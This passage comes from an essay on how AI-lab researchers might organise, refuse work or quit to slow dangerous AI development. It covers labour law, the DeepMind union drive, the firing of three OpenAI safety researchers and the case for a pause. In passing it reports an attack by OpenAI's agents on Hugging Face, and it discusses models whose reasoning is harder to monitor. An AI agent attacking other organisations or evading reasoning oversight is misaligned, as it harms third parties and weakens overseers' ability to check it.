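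Partial automation can be enough to defeat a refusal, though. The company in the running example can manage without 29 of its 100 researchers, so 30 refusals stop the project. Suppose AI agents let it manage without 60, so that stopping the project takes 61. If each researcher is independently 50% likely to refuse, the chance of at least 30 refusals is almost 100%, but the chance of at least 61 is less than 2%.

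Automation might also give a few people more leverage. If only ten people understood how to supervise the agents, a handful of them could perhaps stop the project. But the company would choose those ten, and it would probably avoid known objectors. Nobody knows how quickly this will happen. Organising too early loses researchers some time and perhaps some goodwill, but if they wait too long they may be unable to stop anything.

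### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of competing AI companies signed the three-paragraph statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Society might need to buy time, they argued, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to set a pace for all of them. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

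CNN presented the employees' open letter as a call for a slowdown (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Fortune (2026) more accurately described it as a request for help building tools that could slow development if that ever became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this distinction made the letter so successful, because people could sign it without believing that the time to slow down had come.

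Many of the signatories run the companies concerned. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz pointed out that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing.

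Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, counted the signatures on the evening of 28 July and compared the total with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

By the autumn the total had reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier laboratory employees (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Trask's staff numbers would make it about 5%, but they include sales and administrative staff, whose refusal would matter less to a research project.

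No signatory promised to refuse anything. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive, so her signature reveals little about whether she would defy him. For the same reason, the 9.8% at Anthropic may partly reflect how safe people felt signing. A researcher looking for 29 colleagues to join a refusal could use the list to decide whom to approach, but would still have to ask them whether they would join.

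The statement showed people at rival companies that they shared a worry. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily. In Collins's terms, the signatories are at least a coalition, but they have no procedure for deciding what to do if the government ignores them.

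Some staff at AI laboratories have begun to organise. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public warning about AI, one colleague wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying, according to The Irish Times. Workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss how to organise. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, began as an informal side project to create "stronger safeguards". Alexander writes that it already supports employees who want to organise and is looking into ways to do more. Neither account mentions how many members the group has or whether they have agreed to refuse any work.

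### The campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office have gone furthest towards a union, but by 1 December 2026 they still didn't have a recognised one. Their vote to unionise, reported in May, was the campaign's own and didn't oblige Google to do anything.

| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early May 2026 | Staff voted to unionise | Gave organisers support for their request |
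| 5 May | Staff asked Google to recognise two unions | Left Google free to agree or decline |
| 20 May | Google declined and offered mediated talks | Began the formal process |
| 12 November | The unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee | Asked the committee to confirm enough support for a ballot |
| Not held by 1 December | Statutory ballot | A union win would oblige Google to bargain |

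The two unions are the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the workers wanted to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* reports that they also want Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and mass surveillance, set up independent ethics oversight, and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds. An employee quoted in WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* also called for greater transparency about how customers use the products and some assurance about layoffs caused by automation.

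A right to refuse would give each conscientious objector what she wants, while leaving Google free to find someone else for the work. But it could also make joint refusal much easier. If thirty people had a contractual right to decline a project, they could all use it on the same day with little fear of dismissal, and the assurance problem would almost disappear. Google therefore has more reason to resist this demand than its modest wording suggests.

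The organisers have discussed pressuring Google through "research strikes", in which staff would temporarily stop work on core products such as Gemini, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the campaign before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that companies cannot afford strikes. She added that she wasn't claiming a strike was close.

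Google's public tone has been conciliatory. It refused to bargain over pay, hours and holiday but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks left staff feeling that Google wasn't taking them seriously. John Chadfield, a CWU officer, complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while a company spokesman said Google had acted in good faith throughout. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) relays both statements from WIRED's November report.

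Steinhorn found that managers were wary of pushing too hard against the union, especially after Liguori, a former employee, published her employment contract, which barred staff from criticising DeepMind for life. The company is now considering changing that clause for existing staff. Her disclosure may have prompted this before the union had any legal standing.

The ballot could still fail. It would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people, depending on the report, and the organisers hope that more than half will vote. According to Steinhorn, the union wins if it gets more yes votes than no votes. If 601 of 1,200 staff voted, 301 yes votes would be enough, or about 25% of the office. British law also used to require support from 40% of the staff concerned, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for removing that condition.

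A campaign with a similar level of support can lose heavily if everyone else votes. In November, staff at the British studios of the video-game company Rockstar Games rejected a union by 75.3% to 24.7% on a turnout of 93.2%, so about 23% of the staff voted for it, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar's union wanted to bargain over matters such as pay and overtime, so the result doesn't show how DeepMind's staff feel about military work. But it is a reason not to judge support by how active a campaign is.

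Organisers at Google outside DeepMind can now find out more easily whether workers are able to act together. Since 30 October, British unions have had a right to seek access to workplaces, and the union Prospect has used it to reach an agreement with Google. Prospect can hold sessions in Google's offices and contact staff online, as ITPro reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The deal covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, for which UA.News expects a separate arrangement (*Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*).

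### What British law allows

Google DeepMind argues that its staff can bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which projects they work on. This is close to the legal minimum. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee can require an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The employer may agree to discuss more, but doesn't have to. The staff could win their ballot and still have no legal means of making Google discuss a military contract.

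Workers might try to force the issue by striking. A British union can call a strike without recognition, but it must ballot its members and notify the employer. The union is protected from claims for damages only if the strike concerns a "trade dispute", which must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work.

A 1977 case, *BBC v Hearn*, bears closely on the DeepMind workers' demands. A union at the BBC had threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid, and the Court of Appeal decided that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term saying its members need not work on broadcasts to South Africa while apartheid lasted. A demand for a right to refuse projects on moral grounds is of this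 kind, but a demand to cancel the contract with the Israeli military is not.

Rewording a demand may not be enough, because later judges warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into a trade dispute just by asking the employer for a suitable clause. A court would look at what the staff really wanted, and the CWU's statement about ending military use could count against them. Their case would be stronger if they could show that members objected to doing this work themselves.

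British law is relatively favourable to research strikes. If the union has balloted its members properly over a trade dispute, the employer can't normally dismiss them for taking part, even if they refuse only some of their work. The employer can, however, refuse to pay them for the work they still do. The protection doesn't cover sympathy action, so DeepMind's staff couldn't safely strike in support of workers at another laboratory.

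### A staff body in the United States

Alexander doesn't expect American AI workers to seek an official union, which would need majority support in a secret ballot or the employer's consent. He suggests they rely instead on the law of concerted activity. Two employees behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough, he writes, and people who find the word "union" too adversarial could call it a research council.

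Such a body could ask for better protection for whistleblowers, more staff on safety teams or information about how the company divides its computing power. It could also hold executives to their promises. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks they fall short of that pledge. A staff body could ask Altman to set a date for meeting it, and its members would be well placed to notice if evaluators had less access than employees.

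Alexander's account of the law is broadly right. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees a right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, and forbids employers to punish them for doing so. Two employees can be enough for the right to apply. But the right has limits, and his post leaves out some that matter a great deal to researchers.

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers who form and carry out company policy. A worker's duties matter more than her title, so a "member of technical staff" who directs a team might have no protection. Directing AI agents shouldn't make her a supervisor, since the definition refers to authority over other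 employees. The people a company most needs to keep are often in charge of others, so those with the most leverage may have the weakest legal rights.

Employees must also be acting on their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to distribute a newsletter that discussed the minimum wage and union laws, but it accepted that some causes are too remote from employment to count. Alexander acknowledges this limit and suggests that researchers start with the automation of AI research, because it threatens their own jobs. That seems a sound choice. Whistleblower rules and safety staffing also have a good claim to count as employment issues, but a demand for outside audits of a model may look more like a dispute about the product.

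Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for workers who lawfully strike over economic demands, including working conditions. Alexander describes this as firing strikers once someone else has filled their jobs. Legally, strikers remain employees and have a right to return when a suitable vacancy comes up, but that may never happen.

His post doesn't deal with partial strikes, which are a serious problem for the plan in the running example. American employees who refuse some tasks while still working and drawing pay generally lose the Act's protection. Thirty researchers who refused to build one system but carried on with everything else could therefore be in a worse legal position than if they had walked out. Britain's rules are almost the reverse for a properly balloted action, so a pledge that spans both countries shouldn't prescribe the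 same conduct for everyone without legal advice.

Strikes over military contracts carry a further risk in the United States. The National Labor Relations Act forbids a labour organisation to strike to make one business stop dealing with another if the first business has no part in the other's dispute. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied this rule to dockworkers who refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, even though their motive was political. A strike to make an AI company drop a customer might fall under the same rule. Calling the group a research council wouldn't exempt it, because the Act defines a labour organisation by its purpose.

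Alexander thinks the law protects workers less than the company's own reluctance to fire dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each, which would also be a public relations disaster. That may be true for the dozen stars he has in mind. It is less reassuring for an engineer on a visa, who could be out of the country long before a labour board ordered the company to take her back. The order would also be of little use to her if AI had taken over her job by then.

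### Deals between the staff of rival companies

The most ambitious part of Alexander's proposal is for workers at competing companies to coordinate their refusals. Suppose OpenAI's managers tell researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic will build one first. The researchers could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if their company tried. If they said yes, both groups could refuse, and neither company would need to fear that the other would build the model first.

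This conditional pledge between groups addresses the weakness that allowed other contractors to take over Project Maven. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model. He hopes that a deal between two leading laboratories would give the industry a standard to adopt, or governments a basis for an international agreement.

The companies can't easily agree to slow down together. They fear that such an agreement could breach antitrust law, according to two people who spoke to The Irish Times. Alexander argues that workers have more freedom, and this argument has a legal basis. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that human labour is not an article of commerce. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union is exempt from antitrust law as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups.

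But the exemption suits his purpose badly. He recommends it particularly to staff who trust their executives and want to give those executives options that the law denies them. A union that combines with employers to restrain their competitors risks losing its immunity, as the Supreme Court made clear in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), and the deal looks more like an agreement between companies the more the executives welcome it. The subject of the deal is also a problem, because courts are more willing to exempt agreements about pay and hours than agreements about which products a company will make.

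Alexander concedes that his example may be borderline legal, and that much would depend on whether it looked like "a nod-and-wink deal" between Altman and Amodei. He would welcome such cases anyway, because a lawsuit might still be running when he expects AI to reach human level, the publicity would help, and he expects any penalties to be weak. But other people would be taking that risk, and American antitrust law allows those harmed by an illegal agreement to claim three times their losses. Staff at two laboratories could more safely begin by asking their own employers for protection against automation and telling each other what they had asked for.

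### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff at rival laboratories would also have to discuss designs that their employers keep secret. Alexander's example is a "looped" model, which passes information through some of its layers more than once before producing any text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that this seems to make a model more capable but leaves people with less written reasoning to check. OpenAI's researchers might have to reveal their company's plan to build one in order to ask whether Anthropic's staff would refuse to do so.

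On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of sharing company secrets (*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, The Free Press Journal). The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in the Hindustan Times. After a news article in September described a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model, the company's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him.

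All three had been pressing the industry to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and all deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Each described a different complaint from OpenAI. Korbak said it objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang said she was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her that access, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

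OpenAI denies that it fired the three researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach beyond what the three described in their public letter. They did not specify the breach, and the Associated Press got no further detail for *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

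Alexander writes that the accusations "now seem to be false", and that OpenAI was probably angry about the leak and fired people close to the problem to make a point. These claims go beyond the public evidence. The three have answered the charges in detail and OpenAI has not, which counts in their favour, but no independent body has examined the case. Understanding AI leaves the question open, but notes that a company that had retaliated would have every reason to deny it.

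Staff considering organising have to act without knowing which account is true. Korbak reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns, but Wang warned, in a post quoted by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that there would be more such dismissals unless employees took a stand. The dismissals don't refute Alexander's claim about scarce talent, since a company in a race may find it easier to lose safety researchers than those who make its models more capable. But people who care most about safety may well work on it, so the people most likely to organise could have less leverage than their colleagues.

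A union might have made the process fairer. Under *NLRB v. Weingarten* (1975), American employees with a recognised union can ask for a representative at an interview that they reasonably believe could lead to discipline. A union could also have negotiated a right to written reasons, which the three say they never received. Neither right would have protected someone who had leaked a design, because the right to organise doesn't include a right to share trade secrets.

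Researchers at different companies can reduce this danger by basing a pledge on public information. OpenAI has published tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and in its report on Astra it acknowledges a substantial decline. Staff at several laboratories could agree to refuse work on any model that scored below a stated level on these tests. They could settle the terms, count signatures and check whether a model had scored below that level without telling one another anything about how their models work.

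## Should AI workers quit, stay and organise, or keep building?

Staff at three careful laboratories could keep such a pledge to the letter and then watch a fourth company build the model they had refused to build. Many people who fear advanced AI but work on it anyway give this as their reason. Their race objection runs as follows:

1. Somebody will soon build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever the careful companies do.
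2. A careful company is more likely to make it safe, especially if it is far enough ahead of its rivals to spend time on safety.
3. Most of the people who would refuse to build it work at the careful companies.
4. So an organised refusal would slow those companies more than their careless rivals.
5. So it would make a catastrophe more likely.

The replaceability argument is only that one engineer's refusal changes nothing. The race objection is that refusing does harm, and that better-organised refusal does more harm. One resignation would barely affect a careful company, but 30 refusals could make it lose the lead that the second premise depends on.

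### Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reported the next day that the announcement had drawn 140 million views. Coxon told reporters that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had added to his fears, but that his decision was mostly gradual and emotional. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026) that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity.

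Other staff soon spoke up without leaving. The Irish Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress.

Politicians noticed too. Mowshowitz recounts in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligent AI, had planned to meet one member of Congress, but about six came and asked basic questions. The same post quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues.

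It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused, because the attack on Hugging Face had already frightened people in the laboratories and in Washington. His announcement was also unusual, and a fiftieth resignation might attract little attention. But his case suggests that resigning in public can sometimes achieve something.

### Against stopping alone

Scott Alexander wants AI workers to organise but opposes much of the campaign to get them to quit. In *Against SURA* he argues against a position he calls "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, SURA holds that companies that take alignment (the problem of making AI reliably act as people want) seriously must stop even if their rivals carry on. It also holds that employees who take alignment seriously should quit, whatever their role and however well their company compares with others, and that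 countries should ban or restrict AI progress even if other countries continue.

Alexander divides the alternatives into Plan A, which aims for a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The careful companies first race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously powerful, they pause together and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

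Reconstructed from these replies, Alexander's argument is:

1. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
2. Without one, people's best hope is for careful companies to lead and use their lead well.
3. Persuading careful companies and their staff to stop alone weakens that hope.
4. It may even make a pause less likely.
5. So people should campaign for a pause while helping careful companies prepare for a race.

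He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, called it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

Alexander may also have chosen an easy target. Mowshowitz says few people hold the full position, with no fallback if the race continues. Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a sensible unilateral pause would be limited or conditional. One company would stop research on making models more capable, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. Alexander's third premise is much weaker against a pause the company can end.

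### The case for leaving

Mowshowitz's own argument starts from what the builders are doing:

1. Helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong without a very strong justification.
2. That somebody else would build it is no justification.
3. The hope that a careful company will make it safe is too uncertain to be one.
4. People who quit and say why make a pause more likely.
5. So people who are building it should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop.

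He doesn't treat the first premise as absolute. He says he is no deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results). He allows that a person might decide to build after weighing the pros and cons, but he thinks she shouldn't pretend that she is doing nothing wrong. He also agrees with Alexander that a pause probably won't happen, and calls this his opponent's strongest point.

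On the third premise, Mowshowitz is unsure how hard alignment is, but he sees several ways the chance of catastrophe could exceed 90%. Current methods might not work on much more capable systems. They might work in principle, but the laboratories might apply them badly. Or the companies might succeed and have no good plan for what to do with the AI they had made.

A public resignation could help even if the race continues. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. A careful company that loses a respected researcher might become more careful to keep the rest of its staff. But Wiblin makes the same argument for staff who object loudly and stay, so it doesn't show that leaving is better.

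Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C for a different reason. He argues that if everyone acted as its supporters do, each company that thought itself the careful one would race to get ahead of the rest. He thinks Plan C is much the same as the cruder view that America should build powerful AI first because Americans are the good guys.

Buterin's test counts strongly against racing on the grounds that "we are careful". It counts less against building while rivals do and stopping when they are willing to stop, because if everyone sincerely adopted that rule and could see that the others had, they could all stop.

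### The case for staying to build

Amodei gives the fullest version of the opposing case from inside a laboratory. Mowshowitz quotes his view, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that when many actors can build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously". Amodei thinks the risks of powerful AI depend heavily on its builders' choices, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. If so, a researcher who leaves gives up her influence over those choices.

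Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top". It aims to show that responsible practices are commercially possible and so put pressure on rivals to adopt them. For example, Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A researcher can send this message by refusing to join a careless company, but not by quitting the industry.

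Amodei also points to choices that lost the company money or time. His examples, which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological requests aggressively, supporting California's AI safety law SB 53 and clashing with the Pentagon. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but counts several points in its favour: the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, its models behave better than OpenAI's, and commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

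Quitting also affects those who remain. Alberto imagines two groups in every laboratory, one that builds AI out of fear of what would happen without it and one that builds it because it wants to. He predicts that if the first group leaves, the second will go faster. A safety researcher who stays might notice a dangerous result, argue against a release or refuse to approve a rushed test. Hubinger evidently thinks someone can put the risk of human extinction above 10% and still have reason to work at Anthropic.

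This case is strongest for someone who works on safety. It is weaker for someone who makes models more capable, because she must also show that her company's lead reduces the risk more than her work increases it. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google that autumn because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. The difference between these two kinds of work is missing from calls for everyone to quit "regardless of role", and from the claim that everyone at a careful company makes the world safer by staying.

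The strategy's critics also doubt that the lead is large enough to use. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on safety when it matters most. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, notes that the company has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also cites its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Yet Mowshowitz says that Amodei admits a company can race to the top from second place. If that is possible, Anthropic could let a rival lead and keep much of its influence, and its staff would have less reason to push the frontier forward.

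### Facts and values

Many of these disagreements are about odds, and a simple calculation shows which odds matter. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% under a joint pause, 30% in a race led by a careful company, and 40% in a race led by a careless one. If a pause is 20% likely, the overall chance of catastrophe is 25%, which happens to match Alexander's figure. If the careful staff all leave and their company loses its lead, the chance of a pause must rise from 20% to about 43% to keep the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%.

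But if a careful leader makes little difference, so that the risk in a race led by a careless company is only 32%, the chance of a pause needs to rise only to about 26%. Two people could therefore agree that resignations make a pause somewhat more likely and still disagree about whether to resign, because one trusts Anthropic more.

Nobody has good evidence for any of these percentages. The effect of resignations is the easiest to study, since people can compare polls, hearings and company policies before and after workers quit. The chance that a careful company would succeed at alignment is the hardest, because no one has tried to align a superintelligent system. People also disagree about what a pause would do. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a pause lasting far too long. She compares people who worry about this to a man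 on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

Better evidence wouldn't end the argument, though. Suppose everyone agreed that a researcher's company lowers the chance of human extinction from 31% to 30%. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives in expectation. A consequentialist would tell her to keep building. Somebody else might answer that if the company's own system kills everyone, she will have helped to kill them, and that she had no right to impose this risk on people who never agreed to it. George, the chemist in Williams's story, faces the same question on a smaller scale.

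A third disagreement is about whether researchers are honest with themselves about their motives. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post, describes people who want status and then persuade themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. It says they also find reasons not to support a joint stop. Goodin's test can help a researcher tell whether she is one of them by asking whether she would stop if her rivals did.

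### Two laboratories

Suppose no other laboratory can match A and B, and the staff of each trust their own employer more than they trust the other laboratory. The table shows how likely A's staff think a catastrophe is.

| | B keeps building | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps building | 30% | 20% |
| A stops | 40% | 5% |

A's staff reduce the risk by building if B keeps building, and by stopping if B stops. B's staff see the same table with the 20% and the 40% swapped, so they reason the same way. Like Regan's Whiff and Poof, each group may do the best it can given what the other does, and yet together they leave the risk at 30% when they could have cut it to 5%.

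The race objection is partly sound here, since A's staff shouldn't stop for good if they are sure that B won't. But it gives them no reason to leave things as they are. They could offer B's staff a conditional pledge, which wouldn't slow A down unless B was ready to stop as well. If the stakes are this high and the risk to those who make contact is moderate, A's staff can have a duty to try under Collins's conditions, even though they have no duty to stop alone.

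They might also stop first for a limited time, as Irving suggests. If A stopped permanently while B was building, the risk would fall only if B was more than about 29% likely to follow. If A instead stopped for two months and then resumed, losing some of its lead and leaving the risk at 32%, a 7% chance that B would follow would be enough. Irving warns, however, that a conditional pause isn't simply easier for companies to agree to than an outright one. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence of what their rivals were doing, which companies rarely do. So A's staff should ask for the pause to end on a fixed date unless B has joined it.

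This assumes that both sides mainly want to avoid a catastrophe. If A's owners would accept more than 15 percentage points of extra risk for the profits of building alone, they would prefer to build regardless of what B did. The two companies would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by breaking an agreement that benefits both. Alberto describes the whole industry this way, with each new company founded to stop an untrustworthy older one from winning. A promise isn't enough in such a case, and the staff would need to be able to enforce it by refusing to work if their company broke it. Staff who own a lot of the company's shares may also be tempted to break it.

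### A third laboratory and another country

Suppose a third laboratory, C, is some way behind A and B and won't join them in stopping. If A and B stop for good and C continues, C will eventually build the system alone, at a risk of, say, 45%. Stopping then helps only if it has more than about a 38% chance of getting C to stop too, perhaps because a government uses the time to pass a law. If A and B can resume before C catches up, and the delay raises the risk from 30% to only 33%, about an 11% chance of getting C to stop is enough.

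How far C is behind A and B therefore matters a great deal. With a two-year lead, A and B could pause for a year and still decide later whether to go on, but with a one-month lead they would hardly have time to find out whether C was willing to join them. In that case, staff at A and B would do better to look for colleagues at C before refusing any work, or to agree on narrower limits that C could easily accept, such as not training models whose reasoning people can't monitor.

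A country that doesn't take part is harder for workers to influence. If C is in China, American researchers can't organise its staff. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that two of the most common objections to a coordinated pause are that America would never agree and that China would never agree. Both may be right, but whether each country refuses depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Workers can't negotiate a treaty, but they can ask their government to propose one and help develop ways to check that both sides are complying. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did roughly this.

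A researcher who keeps building because others won't stop has the same reason to state her terms as an undecided member of the team of 100. She should also support outside rules that would bind every company. Some builders may be waiting for such rules. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own.

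Quitting can serve the same purpose if the person then helps colleagues who stayed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned, and encouraged people still in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Former staff can speak to journalists and politicians, run a pledge and keep the list of names where no employer can see it, while current staff can find out which colleagues would sign.

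### Specialists or a broad labour movement

Even a group that spans every frontier laboratory would contain only a few thousand people, and it couldn't stop a new company from hiring others. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, look to workers in general instead. They respond to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred think accidents are unreliable for this because companies can dismiss a small one as a fixable fault, a very large one may come too late, and a dangerous AI might behave well until nobody can stop it.

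They argue that automation would be a better basis for a ban. If AI quickly takes many people's jobs, or people reasonably expect it to, nobody can dismiss this as a technical fault. Unions, small businesses and people who have never thought about extinction would all have a reason to oppose further development, and labour movements could press governments in many countries for a ban at once. A ban meant to protect jobs would also protect people from extinction.

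This plan depends on speed. If AI displaces workers gradually, governments can make small concessions, and each worker may blame herself for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people worried about AI might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, including labour protections and a universal basic income.

They admit that this is ethically dubious, because it would let serious harm happen now to prevent a catastrophe that may never come. It could also increase other dangers, since unemployed experts might misuse AI, angry voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and unstable countries might go to war. They reply that slowing automation probably isn't feasible. A ban on using AI would also let research continue, and much more dangerous systems might arrive all at once when the ban ended.

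Their other defence is that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But that doesn't justify a strategy that aims to stop AI before most of those benefits arrive and opposes compensating the people who lose their jobs. Those people would suffer so that their anger could be useful, much as Andy the baker's assistant needed his customer to be upset. The plan might also depend on secrecy, because some campaigners would be speeding up automation while others recruited its victims. A union that learned its allies were doing this would have good reason to drop them.

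An honest version of this strategy would not try to speed up automation. Workers are likely to face it anyway, and campaigners can help them organise while also supporting unemployment pay and retraining. The movement might be smaller, but its members could know the whole strategy and still support it.

A broad labour movement might still come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred expect widespread automation to come before the most dangerous systems, because investors need to see profits before they will pay for the next model. But the laboratories are automating their own research first, so an AI could become dangerous inside a company while most people still have their jobs. Laboratory staff could act sooner, though automation may take away their leverage just as the wider movement gains strength.

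A researcher at laboratory A should therefore usually start with colleagues at A and B, who can refuse the work directly. A broad labour movement can do more about C, because it can demand a law that covers companies whose staff would never refuse. But its members may care more about jobs than extinction, and could settle for limits on how employers use AI while research continues. Researchers who join the movement can explain why such limits wouldn't stop a laboratory from building something dangerous.

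## By what right could workers block a decision of their employer or government?

If 30 researchers stop an AI system by refusing to build it, they overrule the people who decided to build it, and those people can fairly ask what entitles the researchers to do so. A single engineer who refuses doesn't overrule anyone, because somebody else carries out the decision. The 30 researchers also have to persuade only one another, whereas a labour movement that wants a law against dangerous AI has to persuade a legislature.

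### An unelected veto

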